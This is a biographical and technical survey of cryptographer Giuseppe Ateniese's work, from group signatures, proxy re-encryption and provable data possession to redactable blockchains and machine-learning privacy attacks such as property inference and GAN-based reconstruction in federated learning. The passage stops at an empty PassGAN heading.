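# Giuseppe Ateniese: from cryptography to AI security

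## Education, university posts and honours

Giuseppe Ateniese is an Italian-born cryptographer at George Mason University in Virginia. He became known for methods of protecting data stored on other people's computers. His best-known contributions are to proxy re-encryption, in which a third party converts a message encrypted for one person into one encrypted for another without being able to read it, and provable data possession, in which a server proves that it still holds a file without sending the file back. He also co-designed a blockchain that authorised parties can edit. Since about 2013 he has also worked on the security of machine learning, first on attacks that extract private data from trained models and more recently on the limits of watermarks in AI output. He did nearly all of this work with co-authors.

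### From Salerno to George Mason

Ateniese received his laurea, the Italian equivalent of a master's degree, in computer science from the University of Salerno in 1995 and his doctorate from the University of Genoa in 2000. On his personal page, *Giuseppe Ateniese*, which dates from his later years at Stevens Institute of Technology, he names Alfredo De Santis as his advisor for the first degree and Gene Tsudik for the second. His earliest papers, written with the Salerno group in 1996, are about visual cryptography, which splits a picture into sheets that each look like noise but reveal the picture when the right ones are stacked.

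Tsudik worked outside Genoa, at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich from 1991 to 1996 and then at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute until 2000, according to the biographical notes in *Remarks on “Analysis of one popular group signature scheme” in Asiacrypt 2006* (2009), by Ateniese, Camenisch and colleagues. Ateniese held research posts at both places. The slides of a talk by Ateniese and Tsudik, *Efficient Group Signature Schemes*, list California addresses for both men, so Ateniese's stay there fell sometime between 1996 and 2000. The dates of his time in Zurich are uncertain.

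By 2000 he was at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, the address he used in *A Practical and Provably Secure Coalition-Resistant Group Signature Scheme* (Ateniese, Camenisch and colleagues, 2000). He rose there from assistant to associate professor and helped to found the Information Security Institute. The 2009 paper still lists him as an associate professor there. He next moved to Sapienza University of Rome, though the year of the move is not certain either. He had moved by September 2013, when the cryptographer Daniele Venturi began a postdoctoral position at Sapienza with Ateniese as his sponsor (Venturi, *Curriculum Vitae*).

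Ateniese joined Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, in January 2016 as chair of the computer science department and holder of the David and GG Farber Chair. David Farber, an internet pioneer and Stevens alumnus, endowed the chair because, he said, the department "needed to be sparked". According to Stevens's *Computer Science Legend Dave Farber ’56 Endows Faculty Chair*, the chair made it possible to recruit Ateniese. At the investiture on 5 December 2016, Ateniese said his strategic plan had one line, "to rise in the rankings". From September 2019 he was also a professor in the Stevens business school. At some point he was briefly a visiting professor at Microsoft in Redmond.

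George Mason University hired him in 2021 as Eminent Scholar in Cybersecurity, with an appointment in both computer science and cybersecurity engineering. In the university's *Mason welcomes new Eminent Scholar in Cybersecurity*, he described his role as partly to bridge units, which he had learned to do as a department chair. His staff profile, the university's *Giuseppe Ateniese*, lists him as Professor and Eminent Scholar in the Department of Computer Science. Its biography still places him in Cyber Security Engineering, so he probably still works across both departments. He is also a faculty fellow of the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative, a Virginia research network.

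His co-authors changed with his posts, though several stayed with him across moves. The table draws on the bibliography in dblp's *Giuseppe Ateniese*.

| Period | Main co-authors | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Salerno | Alfredo De Santis, Carlo Blundo, Douglas Stinson | Visual cryptography |
| Doctoral years | Gene Tsudik, Michael Steiner | Group signatures, key agreement among many parties |
| Johns Hopkins | Kevin Fu, Matthew Green, Susan Hohenberger | Proxy re-encryption |
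| Johns Hopkins | Randal Burns, Reza Curtmola, Zachary Peterson, Dawn Song | Provable data possession |
| Johns Hopkins | Breno de Medeiros | Group signatures, special hash functions |
| Sapienza | Luigi Mancini, Angelo Spognardi, Antonio Villani | First machine learning paper |
| Sapienza and Stevens | Daniele Venturi, Bernardo Magri | Signatures that survive sabotage, the editable blockchain |
| Stevens | Briland Hitaj, Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Paolo Gasti | Attacks on shared training, password guessing |
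| Stevens and George Mason | Dario Pasquini, Danilo Francati | Passwords, attacks on shared training |
| George Mason | Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman, Boaz Barak, with Francati and Venturi | Limits of watermarking |

Tsudik was still writing papers with Ateniese in 2011, and De Santis was in 2013. Venturi, now a full professor at Sapienza, has been a co-author since 2012.

### Honours

The US National Science Foundation gave Ateniese its CAREER Award, a grant for early-career researchers, for work on privacy and security. His research on cloud security won him a Google Faculty Research Award, an IBM Faculty Award and the Technical Recognition Award of CISTC, the communications and information security committee of the engineering society IEEE. IBM also gave him a SUR (Shared University Research) award for work on machine learning in security. Ateniese gives no years for these awards, but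 they all predate his move to George Mason. His profile there lists only two later distinctions, the Eminent Scholar title and the fellowship.

He also ranked highly for citations while at Stevens. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens AI, Cybersecurity Expert Ranked Among Top Scholars In World* announced that AMiner, a service created by researchers at Tsinghua University, had placed him seventh in the world among security and privacy scholars for 2007 to 2017, with more than 16,000 citations. A different report, which the university's interim engineering dean mentioned at the 2016 investiture, ranked him 32nd, with 12,000. The two rankings probably used different counting methods, so the exact places mean little. The citation totals do show that other researchers were using his work heavily, most of it from his years at Hopkins or before.

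### Keys, hashes and the group signature scheme of 2000

One of those early papers, which Ateniese published in 2000 with Jan Camenisch, Marc Joye and Tsudik, presents a group signature scheme and is a good introduction to the tools he used later.

Modern cryptography gives each person a pair of linked keys, a public key that is open to everyone and a secret key that stays with its owner. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key will decrypt it. For a digital signature, the owner signs with the secret key and anyone can check the result with the public one. The security rests on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. The other basic tool is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. In a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the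 same output, so the string works as a fingerprint of the input.

Unlike an ordinary signature, a group signature doesn't publicly identify its signer. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the idea in 1991. For example, companies bidding for a contract could form a group and sign their tenders anonymously. Anyone could check that each tender came from a real bidder, and a group manager could later identify the winner while the losers stayed anonymous.

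Early designs had two problems. In many of them the keys or signatures grew with the number of members. In others, members who pooled their membership certificates could compute a fresh one that belonged to nobody, and then sign without any risk of being traced. Ateniese and colleagues set out to prevent this with a scheme whose keys and signatures stay the same size however large the group becomes. It has five procedures (all arithmetic is modulo n, meaning that only the remainder after division by n counts):

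1. Setup. The manager multiplies two secret primes to get n and publishes it with some random numbers a, a₀, g and h. The manager also picks a secret number k and publishes y = gᵏ.
2. Join. A new member obtains a random secret x and shows the manager only aˣ, with a proof that x has the right form. The manager chooses a prime e and computes A, the e-th root of aˣ·a₀. This is possible only because the manager knows the factors of n. The pair (A, e) is the membership certificate, and the member checks that Aᵉ = aˣ·a₀.
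3. Sign. The member picks a new random number w and encrypts A as T₁ = A·yʷ and T₂ = gʷ. A third value, T₃ = gᵉ·hʷ, commits the member to e. The member then adds a proof of knowing an x and an e that fit the encrypted certificate.
4. Verify. Anyone can check the proof with the group's public key.
5. Open. The manager computes T₁/T₂ᵏ, which gives back A, looks up whose certificate it is, and proves that the answer is correct.

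The proof in the third step is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker and reveals nothing else. Normally the checker sends a random challenge and the prover responds. Here the signer generates the challenge by hashing the message together with the values already computed, which also ties the proof to that message. The security argument has to assume that the hash behaves like a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

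Each signature uses a new w, so two signatures by the same member look unrelated to everyone but the manager. The manager has seen aˣ but not x, so they cannot sign in a member's name.

The main theorem is that, under the strong RSA assumption, colluding members cannot make a new certificate, even if all of them take part. The assumption is that, given n and a number z, nobody can feasibly find any u and any e greater than 1 with uᵉ = z. The proof shows how to use a successful coalition to break this assumption. Someone who doesn't know the factors of n plays the manager. They choose all the primes e in advance, set a to z raised to the product of those primes, and make a₀ a random power of a. They can then issue every certificate the coalition asks for, because they can take an e-th root by leaving one prime out of the exponent. If the coalition produces a new certificate whose exponent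 shares no factor with the old primes, the manager can use Euclid's algorithm to turn it into a root of z. A second version of the argument covers exponents that are multiples of an old prime.

The closest competing scheme was published in 1998 by Camenisch and Markus Michels. Its security proof covered only a coalition that receives all its certificates at once, whereas the new scheme's proof allowed attackers to join one at a time and adapt. Joining was also about ten times more efficient in the new scheme.

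Two criticisms followed. In 2003 Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi objected in *Foundations of Group Signatures* that the 2000 paper proved properties of its parts without defining what a secure group signature is. It described anonymity in a single phrase and did not specify whether an attacker could, for example, watch the manager open other signatures. They called it "premature" to speak of proven security. The objection was fair, but it concerned the definitions and was not an attack on the scheme. They supplied two formal requirements that together imply all the informal ones, and a construction that meets both. The construction was too slow to use, and they acknowledged that its basic framework built on earlier work, including the 2000 paper.

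The second criticism seemed more serious. Cao (2006), in *Analysis of One Popular Group Signature Scheme*, argued that the manager could sign for any member. The attack works if the manager knows a number t with a = a₀ᵗ, since the manager can then satisfy the signing equation without x. Ateniese and colleagues replied that the original paper had required parameters that outsiders can verify, which prevents the manager from choosing a and a₀ with a known relation. Deriving both from hashes of public strings is enough. They also gave a fuller proof that the manager cannot frame anyone, and conceded that the 2000 paper had not said exactly how to choose the two numbers. The mathematics therefore holds, but a programmer who worked only from the original description could easily have left the scheme open to this attack.

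The scheme's ideas reached ordinary computers through the trusted platform module, a small security chip that has to prove to a website or an employer's network that it is genuine, preferably without revealing which chip it is. Giving every chip the same key would fail as soon as someone extracted it from one of them. An early alternative sent each new chip identity through a central authority, which could then help to track users. Version 1.2 of the chip's specification instead adopted direct anonymous attestation, a protocol by Ernie Brickell, Camenisch and Liqun Chen that has since gone into millions of chips. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, describes it as essentially a group signature in which the group is all genuine chips and nobody can open a signature to identify the signer. To detect stolen keys, each chip also reveals a value computed from its secret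 key, which the checker compares with the values that known stolen keys would give. The protocol kept the proof techniques of the earlier schemes, but used a different kind of certificate and a setup that needed less computation.

The 2000 design's signatures were too large for some other uses. By 2004, cryptographers had used different mathematics to build group signatures of under 200 bytes for settings such as cars that broadcast signed safety messages.

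Members of a group in the 2000 scheme need the group manager but don't have to trust the manager completely, because the manager can unmask them but can't forge their signatures. In much of Ateniese's later cryptography, the party in that position is an untrusted server, a computer that stores or processes someone's data and may read, lose or alter it. The server's owner may be honest, but the aim is that the data's owner should not have to rely on that.

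## Cryptography for data held by others

Encrypting files before uploading them stops an untrusted server from reading them, but makes them hard to share. To let Bob read a file encrypted for her, Alice can download it, decrypt it, encrypt it again for Bob and upload the result. Or she can give the server her secret key, but then the server can read her files.

### Proxy re-encryption

With proxy re-encryption she doesn't have to do either. Matt Blaze, Gerrit Bleumer and Martin Strauss proposed a scheme for it in 1998. Alice's secret key is a number a and Bob's is a number b. A message m for Alice has two parts, m·g^r and g^(ar), where g is public and r is a fresh random number. Alice uses a to turn g^(ar) into g^r, then divides the first part by g^r to get m. The server, or proxy, holds b/a. It raises g^(ar) to that power to get g^(br), so Bob can decrypt the message with his own key.

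The number b/a reveals too much. If the proxy and Bob work together, they can divide b by b/a to get Alice's secret key. The proxy can also invert the number to convert Bob's messages for Alice, so the scheme only suits people who trust each other equally. A proxy that has the numbers for converting from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol can multiply them to convert Alice's messages for Carol, though Alice never agreed to that.

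Anca Ivan and Yevgeniy Dodis later made delegation one-way by splitting Alice's key into two shares, one for the proxy and one for Bob. But Bob had to store a separate share for each person who delegated to him, and he and the proxy could still recover Alice's key by adding their shares.

In 2005 Ateniese, Fu and colleagues, in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, found a way to give the proxy something less dangerous than b/a. (The other two authors were Matthew Green and Susan Hohenberger.) They used a pairing, a function e that takes two elements of one group and returns an element of another, multiplying the exponents on the way: e(g^x, g^y) = e(g, g)^(xy). With Z as shorthand for e(g, g), the scheme works like this:

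1. Keys. Alice's secret key is a and her public key is g^a. Bob's are b and g^b.
2. Delegation. Alice raises Bob's public key to the power 1/a, which gives the re-encryption key g^(b/a). She doesn't need Bob's help or his secret key.
3. Encryption. The sender picks a random r and computes (g^(ar), m·Z^r). The factor Z^r hides the message.
4. Re-encryption. The proxy computes e(g^(ar), g^(b/a)) = Z^(br) and passes on (Z^(br), m·Z^r).
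5. Decryption. Bob raises Z^(br) to the power 1/b, gets Z^r and divides it out.

Small numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the groups have 11 elements, so that exponents count modulo 11, and take a = 3, b = 5 and r = 4. The inverse of 3 is 4, because 3·4 = 12, which leaves 1. The re-encryption key therefore has exponent 5·4 = 20, which is 9. The sender's g^(ar) has exponent 3·4 = 12, or 1. The proxy's pairing multiplies 1 by 9 and gives Z^9. The inverse of 5 is 9, so Bob gets 9·9 = 81, which leaves 4. That is r, and Z^4 is exactly the factor that hides the message. (With real group sizes Bob gets Z^r but can't work out r itself, and doesn't need to.)

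The proxy now holds g^(b/a) instead of b/a, and recovering the exponent is a discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible in a large group. If Bob and the proxy collude, Bob can still raise the re-encryption key to the power 1/b and get g^(1/a), whose exponent in the example is 4, the inverse of Alice's 3. Pairing this with g^(ar) gives Z^r, so whoever has g^(1/a) can read every message that the proxy could have converted. They still can't compute a, so they can't sign as Alice or read messages sent in a second format, (Z^(ar), m·Z^r), which is for Alice only.

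Ateniese and colleagues considered this an acceptable loss, since Alice had already trusted Bob with those messages. Their reasoning is mostly right, but it leaves out revocation. Before any collusion, Alice can cut Bob off by having the proxy delete his re-encryption key. After colluding, Bob no longer needs the proxy, and he can give g^(1/a) to someone else. The researchers called preventing such transfers the main open problem in the field. They did offer delegations that expire, for example when Alice returns from holiday. These rely on a trusted server that broadcasts a new random value for each period.

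They also had doubts about the mathematics of this version, because its security depends on a problem they said cryptographers had not studied enough. Another version in the same paper gives each user two secret numbers and relies on a better-understood assumption. The proofs for both versions cover an attacker who sees ciphertexts and re-encryption keys, but not one who can submit altered ciphertexts and learn how they decrypt.

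The two-number version was used in a working file system, which was the first implementation of proxy re-encryption the authors knew of. Each file's content key is stored in a "lockbox" encrypted under a master public key. When a user opens a file, an access control server re-encrypts the lockbox for that user. The master secret key stays offline, so someone who breaks into only the server can't decrypt the files.

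Re-encrypting one lockbox took 21.7 milliseconds on the test client, and decrypting the result took 3.4. The delay for users depended on how many lockboxes they had to open. Compared with the same system without re-encryption, reading 1,000 small files took about 44 seconds longer with one key per file and 87 seconds longer with one key per block. For a single 40 MB file, one key per file caused no noticeable delay, but one key per block was prohibitively slow. Compiling the text editor Emacs, which meant reading about 300 files, took hardly any longer with either arrangement. The server handled about 100 re-encryptions a second until roughly 1,000 requests were waiting. These results support using the method for whole files or folders. Another proposed use was letting outside contractors filter spam from a hospital's encrypted email.

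### Provable data possession

A server can lose a file even if it can't read it. A storage company might delete data that nobody has opened for years and resell the space, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. The owner may not find out until it is too late to recover the data from elsewhere.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), which Ateniese and Burns wrote with Reza Curtmola, Joseph Herring, Lea Kissner, Zachary Peterson and Dawn Song, described a way to check that a server still holds a file by testing a random sample of blocks and combining the answers into one short proof. This avoids two problems with a more obvious check, in which the owner keeps a few secret keys, each with the hash it gives for the file, and now and then reveals a key and asks the server for the matching hash. With that check, the server has to read the entire file every time,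 and the owner runs out of prepared hashes.

In 2011, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues gave a longer account of the protocol in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*. The protocol works as follows, with all multiplication modulo N, the product of two secret primes.

1. Tag. The owner has two secret exponents d and e that undo each other, and a secret string v. Treating block number i as a large number bᵢ, the owner computes the tag Tᵢ = (h(v, i)·g^(bᵢ))^d, where h is a hash function. The file and its tags go to the server, and the owner can delete both.
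2. Challenge. The owner sends two short random keys, from which the server derives the numbers of c blocks and a random weight for each. The owner also sends g^s, where s is a fresh secret.
3. Prove. The server raises each sampled block's tag to its weight and multiplies the results to get a single value T. It multiplies each block by its weight and adds these up to get M. Then it computes (g^s)^M, hashes that, and returns the hash together with T.
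4. Check. The owner raises T to the power e, which removes d, and divides out the h(v, i) factors. What remains is g^M. The owner raises this to the power s, hashes it and compares the result with the server's hash.

Each part of the scheme blocks a way of cheating. The block number inside the tag stops the server from answering with a different block. The weights change every time, so the server can't throw away the blocks and keep only some sums of them. The fresh s stops the server from replaying an old answer.

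If the server has lost t of n blocks and the owner samples c blocks, the chance of catching at least one missing block is about 1 − (1 − t/n)^c. If 1% of the blocks are missing, 300 samples detect the loss about 95% of the time and 460 samples about 99%. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the file's size, so 460 are still enough for a 4 GB file split into a million blocks. For that file, the challenge takes 168 bytes, the reply takes 148 bytes, and the tags add 128 MB to what the server stores.

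Sampling often misses small losses. If one block out of 10,000 is missing, checking 460 blocks finds it less than 5% of the time, and one missing block can ruin an encrypted file. The method works well against a company that deletes data to save money, since it would have to delete a lot, but poorly against one that hides a small accidental loss.

The speed measurements come from a lighter variant in which every weight is 1. It checked a 64 MB file in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without sampling, and the disk was the bottleneck. But this variant only proves that the server has the sum of the sampled blocks, so a server could in principle store sums in advance instead of the blocks. With 1,000 blocks and samples of 101, it would need about 10^140 sums to be sure of passing.

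#### The correction to public verifiability

The 2007 paper also described a version that lets anyone, not just the data's owner, check the server. In October of that year Ateniese and colleagues reported an error in that version's proof. They had assumed without justification that two numbers would almost always have no common factor. The error did not affect the main scheme.

The repair limits the size of the blocks. In the public version the server sends M itself, and the proof works only if the prime e does not divide the difference between a false M and the true one. If both are less than half of some bound, and e is larger than the bound, e can't divide the difference unless the two are equal. Sending M makes the reply slightly larger than a block, whereas the private version's reply is only 148 bytes. But the public version doesn't need an unusual assumption behind the private one,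 which is roughly that anyone who produces a number together with its s-th power must know how to write that number as a power of g.

#### Proofs of retrievability

In 2007 Juels and Kaliski independently addressed the same problem in *PORs*, but they wanted proof that the owner could get the whole file back. Their method encrypts the file, adds an error-correcting code and inserts random check blocks, called sentinels, that the server can't tell from the rest. To test the server, the owner asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions. If 20% of the file is gone, each sentinel checked has about a one in five chance of exposing the loss, so checking a few hundred is practically certain to expose it. If only a few bits are gone, the test will probably miss them, but the code repairs them.

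This protects against small losses, but it makes the file about 15% larger and limits the number of checks, because the owner reveals each sentinel by asking for it. Provable data possession allows unlimited checks and works on unencrypted files such as public archives. Juels and Kaliski called this rival design elegant but criticised its heavy computation. They also pointed out that it defined security in terms of correct answers, not directly in terms of how much of the file could be recovered.

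The 2011 paper accepted the need for error correction and added it. Juels and Kaliski had shuffled the entire encoded file so that a server could not target blocks that depend on each other. That makes ordinary reading slow, because neighbouring data is scattered across the disk. Ateniese and colleagues left the original data in order, and shuffled and encrypted only the redundant blocks. In simulations, an attacker did very little better against this scheme than against full shuffling. With reasonable settings, the chance of damaging a file without being caught fell from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. By then the two approaches had become fairly similar.

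#### Changing files and counting copies

The original protocol was for files that don't change. If the owner edited block i and made a new tag with the same number, the server could keep the old block and its old tag, which would still pass. Worse, the server could divide the old tag by the new one to get g^(d(b − b′)), where b and b′ are the old and new contents, and use this to forge tags for contents the owner never wrote. The owner therefore has to use a new number for every change and remember which numbers are current.

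In 2008 Ateniese, Roberto Di Pietro, Luigi Mancini and Tsudik published a version that allows the owner to change, delete and append blocks, but the number of checks must be fixed in advance. The following year Chris Erway and colleagues removed that limit and allowed insertions anywhere. They kept the tags in a structure called a skip list, and the owner stores and updates a short summary of it. With this structure, the size of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

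A customer who pays for three copies of a file can't tell from an ordinary possession proof whether the server keeps three or just one. Curtmola, Osama Khan, Burns and Ateniese extended provable data possession to multiple copies in 2008. The problem became more pressing with Filecoin, a network that pays strangers to store data. Protocol Labs' *Proof of replication* (2017) defined a proof that each copy takes up its own physical space, and reviewed provable data possession among the existing methods.

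Filecoin makes each copy slow to encode, so that a server that threw a copy away would not have time to rebuild it before its answer was due. According to *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020), most replication schemes still directly use a possession or retrievability proof to check the encoded copies.

Ateniese returned to the subject at the CRYPTO conference in 2024, with Foteini Baldimtsi, Matteo Campanelli, Danilo Francati and Ioanna Karantaidou. In existing schemes, the number of challenges and the computation grow with the number of stored files, which has made it hard for Filecoin to expand. *Advancing Scalability in Decentralized Storage* (2024) replaces random sampling with the evaluation of polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree k can agree at no more than k points, so a single evaluation at a random point can test a large amount of data at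 once, while sampling tests only the selected blocks.

### The editable blockchain

Provable data possession is for owners who fear that their data will disappear. With a blockchain, the problem can be that nobody can remove data. A blockchain is a list of records, grouped into blocks, and many computers hold identical copies of it. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old block breaks its link to the next. This permanence suits a currency, but Bitcoin transactions can also carry arbitrary data. People have used them to store child abuse images and private information, which every computer with a full copy then has to keep.

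In *Redactable Blockchain* (2017), Ateniese, Magri, Venturi and Ewerton Andrade proposed a blockchain that authorised parties can edit. Their main tool is a chameleon hash, a hash function for which the holder of a secret key can find different inputs with the same output. Without the key, finding such inputs is as hard as it is for any good hash function.

The classic example, by Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin, hashes a message m with a random number r as g^m·y^r, where y = g^k and k is the secret key. The hash is therefore g^(m + kr). To replace m with m′, the key holder picks r′ so that m′ + kr′ gives the same exponent. For example, if exponents are taken modulo 11 and k = 3, m = 2 and r = 5, the exponent is 2 + 15 = 17, which reduces to 6. Changing the message to 7 requires r′ = 7, because 7 + 21 = 28 also reduces to 6.

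This version has a serious flaw for a public ledger. Anyone who sees both pairs can compute k as (m − m′)/(r′ − r), here −5/2, which is 3 modulo 11, so a single edit would let everyone edit. In 2004, Ateniese and Breno de Medeiros designed a chameleon hash that avoids this by masking the key with a new random number at each edit, but its proof relied on an idealised model of the underlying group. Ateniese and colleagues later gave a general method for building such hashes without that model.

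In a Bitcoin-like chain, a block contains the link s to the previous block, its contents x and a counter. Computers called miners search for a counter that makes the block's hash fall below a set limit, and this work makes the chain hard to rewrite. The hash has an inner layer, which covers s and x, and an outer layer, which covers the inner result and the counter. The editable design makes only the inner layer a chameleon hash and stores its random number in the block. To edit the block, the key holder replaces x with x′ and computes a new random number that gives the same inner hash. The outer hash then stays the same, so the next block's link still holds and nobody has to repeat the mining. To delete a block, the key holder changes the following block's link to point to the block before the deleted one, and computes a new random number that keeps the following block's inner hash the same.

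Who should have the key depends on the application. In a bank's private ledger, a single auditor could hold it. Otherwise, several parties can each hold a share and compute an edit together without assembling the key. The paper mentions judges, the International Monetary Fund and Interpol as possible key holders. If everyone loses the key, the chain becomes an ordinary permanent one.

The consulting firm Accenture worked with the researchers on a prototype for private blockchains, based on the open-source Hyperledger software. In the paper's design, computers that already hold the chain can compare an edit with their old copies, but computers that join later can't detect the change. Accenture's prototype instead leaves a permanent "scar" on every edited block. This makes abuse much easier to spot, and is probably the better choice wherever users have reason to distrust the editors. Accenture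 and GSC Secrypt own the US patent that followed in May 2018, *Rewritable blockchain* (Ateniese, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2018), which covers editing both with and without visible traces.

The prototype drew wide press coverage and a good deal of criticism. Ateniese's older web page lists a Reuters headline saying that Accenture "breaks blockchain taboo". Critics objected that people use a blockchain so that they don't have to trust anyone not to change the records, and that an editor's key requires that trust again. Consult Hyperion's *Mutable and immutable blockchains* described the options as a chain that is "mutable by consensus, or mutable by a dictator".

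Ateniese and colleagues replied that blockchains were never completely permanent. In 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called the DAO, users of the Ethereum blockchain agreed to switch to a version of the chain that undid the theft. Such a switch, called a hard fork, is practical only for recent events, because it invalidates every later block. They also argued that editing would be rare and that ordinary users would still be unable to change anything. The law may also require editing, since the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, with fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. They answered the objection that old copies would survive somewhere by saying that the purpose was to let honest operators comply with the law, since nobody can erase information from every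 computer that has held it.

These replies are convincing for a private ledger, whose members already know each other and have to obey regulators, though a company might still ask why it needs a blockchain when an ordinary database with a good audit log can also be corrected. The replies are much less convincing for Bitcoin. Its existing blocks use ordinary hashes, so the method could not remove what is already in them, and its users have no obvious authority to give a key to.

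Magri later took a different approach for open networks. In *Redactable Blockchain in the Permissionless Setting*, Deuber, Magri and Thyagarajan (2019) judged earlier proposals for such networks "far from feasible" and proposed that miners vote on each edit, so that nobody has to hold a secret key.

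## The move into machine learning security, 2013 to 2022

Ateniese's storage work dealt with files that an owner hands to an untrusted server. From 2013 he also studied what a trained machine learning model reveals about data that its owner has kept private. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on a set of examples. The parameters depend on the examples, so someone who can read the parameters may be able to infer information about the examples.

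### Inferring a property of the training data

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici et al., 2013), written while Ateniese was at Sapienza, describes a company whose speech recogniser outperforms its rivals' products only because it was trained on better data. The attacker is a competitor who has a copy of the trained classifier, knows which algorithm produced it and can read all its parameters, but has never seen the training data. The other co-authors were Luigi Mancini, Angelo Spognardi, Antonio Villani and Domenico Vitali, and a journal version followed in 2015.

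The competitor picks a property to test, for example whether every speaker had an Indian accent. They build many training sets of their own, some with the property and some without, and train a classifier on each. They then train another classifier, which the paper calls a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups of classifiers apart by their parameters. Finally, they run the meta-classifier on the parameters of the product they are attacking.

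For the speech test, the researchers used 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, a public collection. Their recogniser stores averages and variances for each basic sound of English, and they ran the meta-classifier on each sound separately. It classified 922 of 1,016 test cases correctly, or 91%. When the researchers kept only the five sounds that best separate the accents, it classified 306 of 314 correctly, or 97%. A second experiment used a classifier that sorts internet traffic into web browsing and address lookups. The meta-classifier detected, with about 96% accuracy, whether the training data had included visits to Google.

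These conditions were easy because either all of the data in a training set had the property or none of it did. The researchers acknowledged that nobody would sell a classifier trained on such lopsided data. They had no legal permission to attack a commercial product. The experiments show that the leak exists, but they provide little evidence of how precisely an attacker could measure, for example, a 60% share of female voices.

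The attack, now known as property inference, reveals a fact about the whole dataset and nothing about any one person in it, so the standard defence, differential privacy, doesn't stop it. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result hardly depends on any single record. Formally, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any result t, the probability of getting t from D₁ is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from D₂. A small ε means strong privacy. But if 9,000 of 10,000 recordings come from Indian speakers, removing one recording changes the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a model can protect every individual and still reveal that 90% of the recordings come from Indian speakers. Ateniese and colleagues also tested the attack on a traffic classifier with noise added during training, and could still clearly detect the presence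 of Google traffic.

Later work extended the attack to language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained models further on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to estimate the share of female patients and the frequency of conditions such as digestive disorders. In one attack, which needs no access to the parameters, they had the model write many new conversations and counted how many had the property. Their other attack follows the 2013 design, with a set of practice models trained on known proportions, but it compares how often certain words appear in the output. For this, the attacker must have similar data and know how the model was trained and on how many examples. Both attacks succeeded, though which did better depended on the type of training and on where in the conversation the property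 appeared.

A year later, the same group proposed a defence in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026). They gave a finished model extra training to push its output towards a chosen proportion, such as a publicly known average. An attacker who estimates the proportion by counting outputs then gets the chosen figure instead of the true one. The defence worked against both attacks and did little harm to the model's usefulness. However, the model's owner has to decide in advance which property to hide, and the researchers considered it generally infeasible to make every possible attack return the same false figure.

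### Imitating another participant's data

Collaborative learning, also called federated learning, lets participants such as hospitals or phone users train a model together without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and shares only parameter updates, which a server combines. In 2015 Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed a version in which participants share only some of their updates, with noise added for differential privacy.

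After moving to Stevens, Ateniese worked with Briland Hitaj, a doctoral student, and Fernando Pérez-Cruz on an attack against this design. The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real examples. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) compares the generator to a police artist who has never seen the suspect but improves the sketch with a witness's feedback.

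The attacker here is an ordinary participant who doesn't control the server. They see the shared model change each round and know the names of the categories other participants are training it on. Since the shared model has learned to recognise the victim's category, the attacker can use it as the discriminator and train a generator against it. The attacker also feeds the generator's fake images back into the joint training under a false label. The victim's copy of the model then has to learn finer differences between the real images and the fakes, which puts more detail about the real images into the shared parameters.

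The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. The attacker produced recognisable copies of the victim's digits even when both sides shared only 10% of their parameters. In the largest test, 40 honest participants each held pictures of one person, and an attacker with no data reconstructed one of the faces. The results are mostly side-by-side pictures, which show a good likeness but not how often the attack would succeed.

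Adding noise did not stop the attack. Shokri and Shmatikov had applied differential privacy to single records, which prevents an attacker from learning whether a particular photograph was in the training set. The GAN relies instead on the model's ability to recognise the category, without which the model would be useless to the honest participants too. The attack still worked with an ε of 100 or 10 for each parameter. With an ε of 0.01, both the attack and the training failed.

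That experiment is weak evidence because an ε of 10 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. Hitaj and colleagues agreed that such values were very large. Their argument from the purpose of record-level privacy is sound and doesn't depend on the numbers. They said that participant-level privacy, which hides everything a person contributes, would block the attack, but that nobody yet knew how to build a practical system with it.

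The attacker gets a typical member of a category, not an actual record. The paper discussed this limitation with examples. If the victim holds ordinary medical records, the GAN will generate ordinary-looking records and the attacker may learn nothing. If all the patients have cancer, the fake records reveal that, even though the patients in them don't exist. And if the category is "pictures of Alice", a typical member looks like Alice. In the face experiment, each category was one person, so the result looked more alarming than it would for a category with thousands of contributors. The paper called collaborative learning "fundamentally broken", which is too strong as a general verdict but fair when one participant's data makes up a whole category.

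Other researchers soon found more direct leaks. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues, and later Jonas Geiping and colleagues, showed that a server that sees one participant's update can recover close approximations of the training images by searching for images that would have produced that update. These attacks avoid the objection about typical members, but they require access to individual updates.

### PassGAN

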